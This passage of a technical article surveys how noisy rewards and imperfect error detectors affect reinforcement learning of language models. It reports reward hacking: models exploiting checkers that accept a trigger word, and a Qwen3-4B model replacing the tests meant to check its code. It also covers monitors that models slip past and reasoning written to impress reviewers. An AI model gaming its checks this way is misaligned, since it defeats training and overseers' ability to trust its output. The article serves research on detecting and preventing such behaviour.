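An outcome reward also can't protect against an error that doesn't affect the score. If the answer checker accepted anything within 5p of £7.20, the rounded route would pass with £7.24. The two routes could then earn about the same outcome reward, so the 0.08 would determine which one training favours. Similarly, an unjustified claim in a proof doesn't lower the score if the checker reads only the conclusion.

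There is also nothing to offset the detector's blind spots on questions that the model always fails. The success probability is zero whichever step the model chooses, so the outcome reward is the same for every step, but error-token penalties still apply.

### What experiments with noisy rewards found

The closest evidence comes from experiments that put mistakes into the reward for whole answers. Rewarding a wrong answer is like missing an error, and withholding the reward from a right answer is like wrongly flagging a token.

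Rad and colleagues describe the quality of such a reward by

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

where TPR is the share of right answers that receive the reward and FPR is the share of wrong answers that do. If acceptance means the absence of a flag, these shares are $1-f$ and $1-d$, so $J$ equals $d-f$ and their condition is the one derived above. Their theory predicts that accuracy rises when $J$ is positive, stays level when it is zero and falls when it is negative. They tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python programs while flipping some of the rewards at random. Accuracy on new problems changed direction at about $J = 0$, as predicted.

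Rad and colleagues conclude that noise changes how fast a model learns but not where it ends up. With $J$ at 0.5, training should take roughly twice as long. That conclusion assumes unlimited training. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, lists scores for these runs at $J = 0.3$. The model scored 16.0 when most of the mistakes were rejected right answers and 14.6 when most were accepted wrong ones, compared with 20.8 without noise. So accepting wrong answers did more damage than rejecting right ones, even with the same $J$.

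By design, the noise in this experiment didn't depend on what the answer contained, so the experiment couldn't include a hidden error. In the three-option example, $J$ averaged over all errors starts at 0.71, which would lead the theory to predict steady learning, but $J$ for the hidden error alone is −0.08.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, that no level of noise is safe. Earlier work had reported that a model could learn almost as well from reference answers that were all wrong as from correct ones. Zhu and Kang checked that data set, made up of a model's own answers that had been marked incorrect, and found that at least 16% of them were right. Some questions had several valid answers, and in other cases the checking program had failed to recognise an equivalent form.

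After removing these, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 12,769 problems with truly wrong answers. Its accuracy on the MATH-500 test was 9 points lower than after training on correct answers, and no better than after training that rewarded only the format. When they mixed correct and wrong reference answers, accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong ones grew, by 1.5 points at 10% wrong and 9.8 points at 100%. Slow learning probably doesn't explain the gap, because they trained for three epochs and saw no improvement after that.

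Zhu and Kang's explanation is close to the worry about entrenchment. They describe a confirmation bias loop, in which training rewards the model for mistakes it was already inclined to make. The wrong reference answers came from the model being trained, so it already tended to give them. It earned 149% more reward on this data than on the correct data, and it became more certain of its choices sooner. The trained model was slightly better than the untrained one with a single attempt, but up to 6.1% worse with several.

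The two claims about noise are easier to reconcile if we consider each question separately. If 10% of the reference answers are wrong, $J$ averaged over the data is still at least about 0.8. But on a question with a wrong reference, the reward always rejects the right answer and sometimes accepts a wrong one, so $J$ is negative. The theory of Rad and colleagues then predicts that the model will learn the wrong answer to that question, even if the average $J$ is high. A detector that consistently misjudges one kind of step has the same effect on those steps.

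When Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers as reference answers, almost no answer could match them, so $J$ was close to zero. The theory predicts little change in that case, but accuracy fell 6.7% to 27.8% below that of the untrained model.

They also tested mistakes that people had made. In a sample of 600 questions from a data set for turning English questions into database queries, they found and corrected errors in 372. Accuracy was 5.7% to 12.1% lower when models with 32 to 685 billion parameters learned from the original questions rather than the corrected ones. These models are much larger than those in most of the experiments on token penalties, so consistent labelling mistakes can harm large models too.

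### Errors that a model can and can't exploit

According to Gupta and Joshi, the pattern of errors in the reward matters more than how often they occur. Random mistakes mostly slow learning. Accuracy can stop improving or collapse when wrong answers earn reward for having some feature that the model can learn to produce. Consistent mistakes that the model can't exploit lower accuracy gradually or do limited harm.

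Egashira and colleagues trained models on arithmetic with a deliberately flawed checker that accepted any answer containing a particular word or phrase. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% without the flaw. When it was "Certainly" at the start of the answer, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. A flaw that worked only half the time did not cause this damage, because the model gained too little from it.

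The harm in those tests tracked how much the feature raised the reward, multiplied by how often the model produced it before training. Both numbers are small for the hidden error in the three-option example (0.08 and 2%), which suggests that such an error would spread slowly, if at all, during a normal run. The risk is greater for an error that the model already makes often and the detector almost never flags.

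Errors that a detector consistently misses don't always spread, and some seem to do little harm. In another experiment from the survey, incomplete software tests accepted wrong programs and raised the training reward by 8.37 points. Accuracy on separate tests hardly changed, and the wrongly accepted programs did not become more common over 800 training steps.

A detector's accuracy can still fall as the model changes. Gupta and Joshi cite a detector that worked without reference answers and rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model, but only 17% of those from a stronger one. Nobody was training the models against that detector, so the fall came only from the change in the answers. A similar decline occurs in the three-option example once the visible errors have gone. Testing the detector only before training would miss this decline, so Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring its errors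 on the model's own answers at both the start and the end of training.

In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using a reliable checker at every tenth step was enough to turn a permanent halt in progress into a delay. Preventing a collapse required using it at every second step, and even then the model kept producing the word that triggered the flaw. So an outcome reward may keep accuracy up without removing the habit the model learned from the faulty signal.

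Most of this evidence comes from Qwen models and mathematical tasks. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. The experiments also tested rewards for whole answers, where a missed error can earn a positive advantage. With a pure error-token penalty, a missed error has an advantage of zero, so it can become more likely only if its alternatives become less likely.

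### Errors rewarded inside right answers

An outcome reward can also entrench errors. If run B had corrected its second mistake and ended with £7.20, GRPO would have rewarded every token in it, including the false £0.08 in step 3. Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026) call this positive-credit contamination in *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens*. They had Claude Opus 5.5 mark the errors in rewarded answers from the first 50 training updates of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Claude found between 1,942 and 3,119 faulty tokens at each checkpoint, so the problem persisted.

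Their remedy is called TACO, though it is unrelated to the work of the same name on models that call tools. It looks for tokens that were far less likely than the model's usual choice in that context. If a token has probability $p$, its risk score is

$$r = \ln\frac{1}{p} - H - \ln\frac{1}{\alpha}$$

Here $\ln(1/p)$ measures how surprising the token was, $H$ is the average surprise that the model expects at that position, and $\alpha$ is a threshold, set to 0.01. If the score is positive and the answer was right, TACO multiplies the token's reward by

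$$1 - 0.9\,(1-e^{-r})$$

A very unlikely token therefore keeps at least a tenth of its reward. Lou and colleagues keep this minimum so that the model can still learn from unusual tokens that turn out to be useful. They don't change the penalties on tokens in wrong answers.

This works on slips, but it misses mistakes that the model makes with confidence, including errors that have already become habits. With the earlier probabilities of 0.70 for £0.08, 0.20 for £0.80 and 0.10 for £8, $H$ is 0.80, and TACO reduces the reward only for tokens with a probability below about 0.0045. A token with a probability of 0.001 would keep 30% of its reward, but the false £0.08 would keep all of it.

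Four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters did score higher with TACO than with GRPO, by 2.2 to 3.2 points on average over eight benchmarks in mathematics and science. When Lou and colleagues trained the two smaller models for twice as long, accuracy on one competition levelled off and then declined with GRPO, but kept rising with TACO.

For the smallest model, TACO raised the average from 28.6% with GRPO to 31.8%. Removing the whole reward from the risky tokens gave 29.1%. Taking the same amount of reward as TACO, but from randomly chosen tokens, lowered the average to 27.0%. Here too, a poorly targeted correction did worse than none, even though it only reduced rewards and added no penalties.

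### Penalising flagged answers or dropping them

If a detector is unreliable, developers can leave flagged answers out of training instead of penalising them. *Steering RL Training* compares the two approaches on a case of reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task. Qwen3-4B was learning to solve programming problems, but a loophole let its program replace the tests meant to check it. The model found the loophole within about 100 training steps. Without intervention, 79% of its final answers were wrong programs that passed by replacing the tests.

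The experiments used five monitors: one that was always right, one that was right 90% of the time, one that was right 70% of the time, a probe that read the model's internal activity, and a judge model. Each flagged answer either received a penalty equal to the reward for a correct program or was left out of the update. Each combination was run three times.

With the perfect monitor, penalties kept reward hacking at about 0%, and dropping flagged answers kept it at 0.9%. The trained models also solved more problems than one trained without the loophole. But the model trained by dropping flagged answers increasingly wrote its own tests alongside correct programs. The monitor didn't flag this, and nothing discouraged it.

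Penalties were also more reliable with imperfect monitors. Reward hacking rose above 20% in one of the 15 runs with penalties and in four of the 15 with dropping. But at the same monitor accuracy, the models trained with dropping solved 2.3 percentage points more problems. When a monitor wrongly flags an honest answer, dropping the answer only wastes it, while penalising it teaches the model to avoid whatever it contained.

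The judge model was right only about half the time during training, yet penalties based on it still kept reward hacking low. It caught 85% to 95% of the hacks. If hacks were rare, 50% accuracy means it also flagged about half of the honest answers. The detection rate $d$ still exceeds the false-alarm rate $f$, so the penalties discourage hacking overall, but they also greatly reduced the trained model's coding ability. Dropping the flagged answers instead of penalising them failed to prevent reward hacking in two of three runs.

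Overall accuracy was a poor guide to which monitor would prevent reward hacking. Penalties based on the probe, which was right about 80% of the time, led to no reward hacking, while those based on the monitor that was right 90% of the time led to an average reward hacking rate of 15%, because one of its three runs failed.

The failed run shows why catching most errors may not be enough. An answer in the correct format earned 0.5, and passing the tests earned another 3. The monitor caught 90% of the hacks and took away the 3, but the other 10% kept the full 3.5. On average, a hack earned

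$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8$$

An honest attempt that failed earned only 0.5, so the model did better by hacking whenever it couldn't solve the problem. Raising the penalty from 3 to 4 would lower the average reward for a hack to −0.10, but every false alarm would also carry the larger penalty.

These penalties applied to whole answers. *Steering RL Training* suggests that flagging individual tokens might reduce the damage to honest work, but says such detectors are hard to build for realistic cases. The experiments covered only one small model and one main loophole, and results varied a lot between runs.

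Training against a monitor can also make misbehaviour harder for that monitor to detect. OpenAI said in September 2026 that automated graders do not have access to the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Developers can't apply the same restriction if they want to penalise errors in that reasoning, because their detector has to read it.

### A proposal to divide the reward among steps

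*Deliberative Credit Assignment* describes a different use for a detector. The final answer alone decides whether the model earns a reward, and separate reviewer models then identify which reasoning steps contributed to the result. Only those steps receive the reward. Training could use only the parts of the reasoning on which several reviewers agree. In another version, the reviewers rewrite the reasoning without the useless steps, and the model trains on the edited text.

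The idea is still theoretical, with experiments planned but no results. The main claim is that it would reward faithful reasoning, which includes the information the model actually used to reach its decisions. Reviewers can see only the written text, so they should identify the useful steps more accurately when the text is faithful. The model would then learn more from faithful answers than from unfaithful ones.

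The proposal lists several ways in which this could fail:

- If the model's reasoning is mostly unfaithful at the start, the reviewers could credit the wrong steps, and training could make the model worse.
- The model could learn to write reasoning that looks well structured to the reviewers without being faithful.
- Reviewing every training example with outside models is expensive.
- Reviewers may stop agreeing on tasks that are less structured than mathematics.
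- Faithful reasoning may not improve performance, because a model might do as well by finding the answer some other way and justifying it afterwards.
- A model that reviews itself might improve just as much, which would remove the incentive to write reasoning that others can follow.

The proposal tries to prevent gaming by letting reviewers decide only how to divide the reward, so the model can't increase the total by impressing them. This works only if the total is fixed. In the simplest version, every token in a useful step receives a reward, so an answer with more useful steps could receive a larger total. VPPO had a similar weakness, which led its model to split its work into many tiny steps. Dividing a fixed total among the useful tokens would avoid this.

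Tying the reward to the final answer would protect against some hidden errors. Suppose the reviewers credit the sound step in 90% of successful answers and the rounded price in 98%, slightly favouring the error. With the earlier success probabilities, the sound step would earn an average of 0.85 × 0.90, or about 0.77, and the rounding 0.30 × 0.98, or about 0.29, so training would strongly favour the sound step. But if the checker accepted the rounded answer and both routes succeeded 85% of the time, the rounding would earn about 0.83, still against 0.77 for the sound step, and would slowly replace it.
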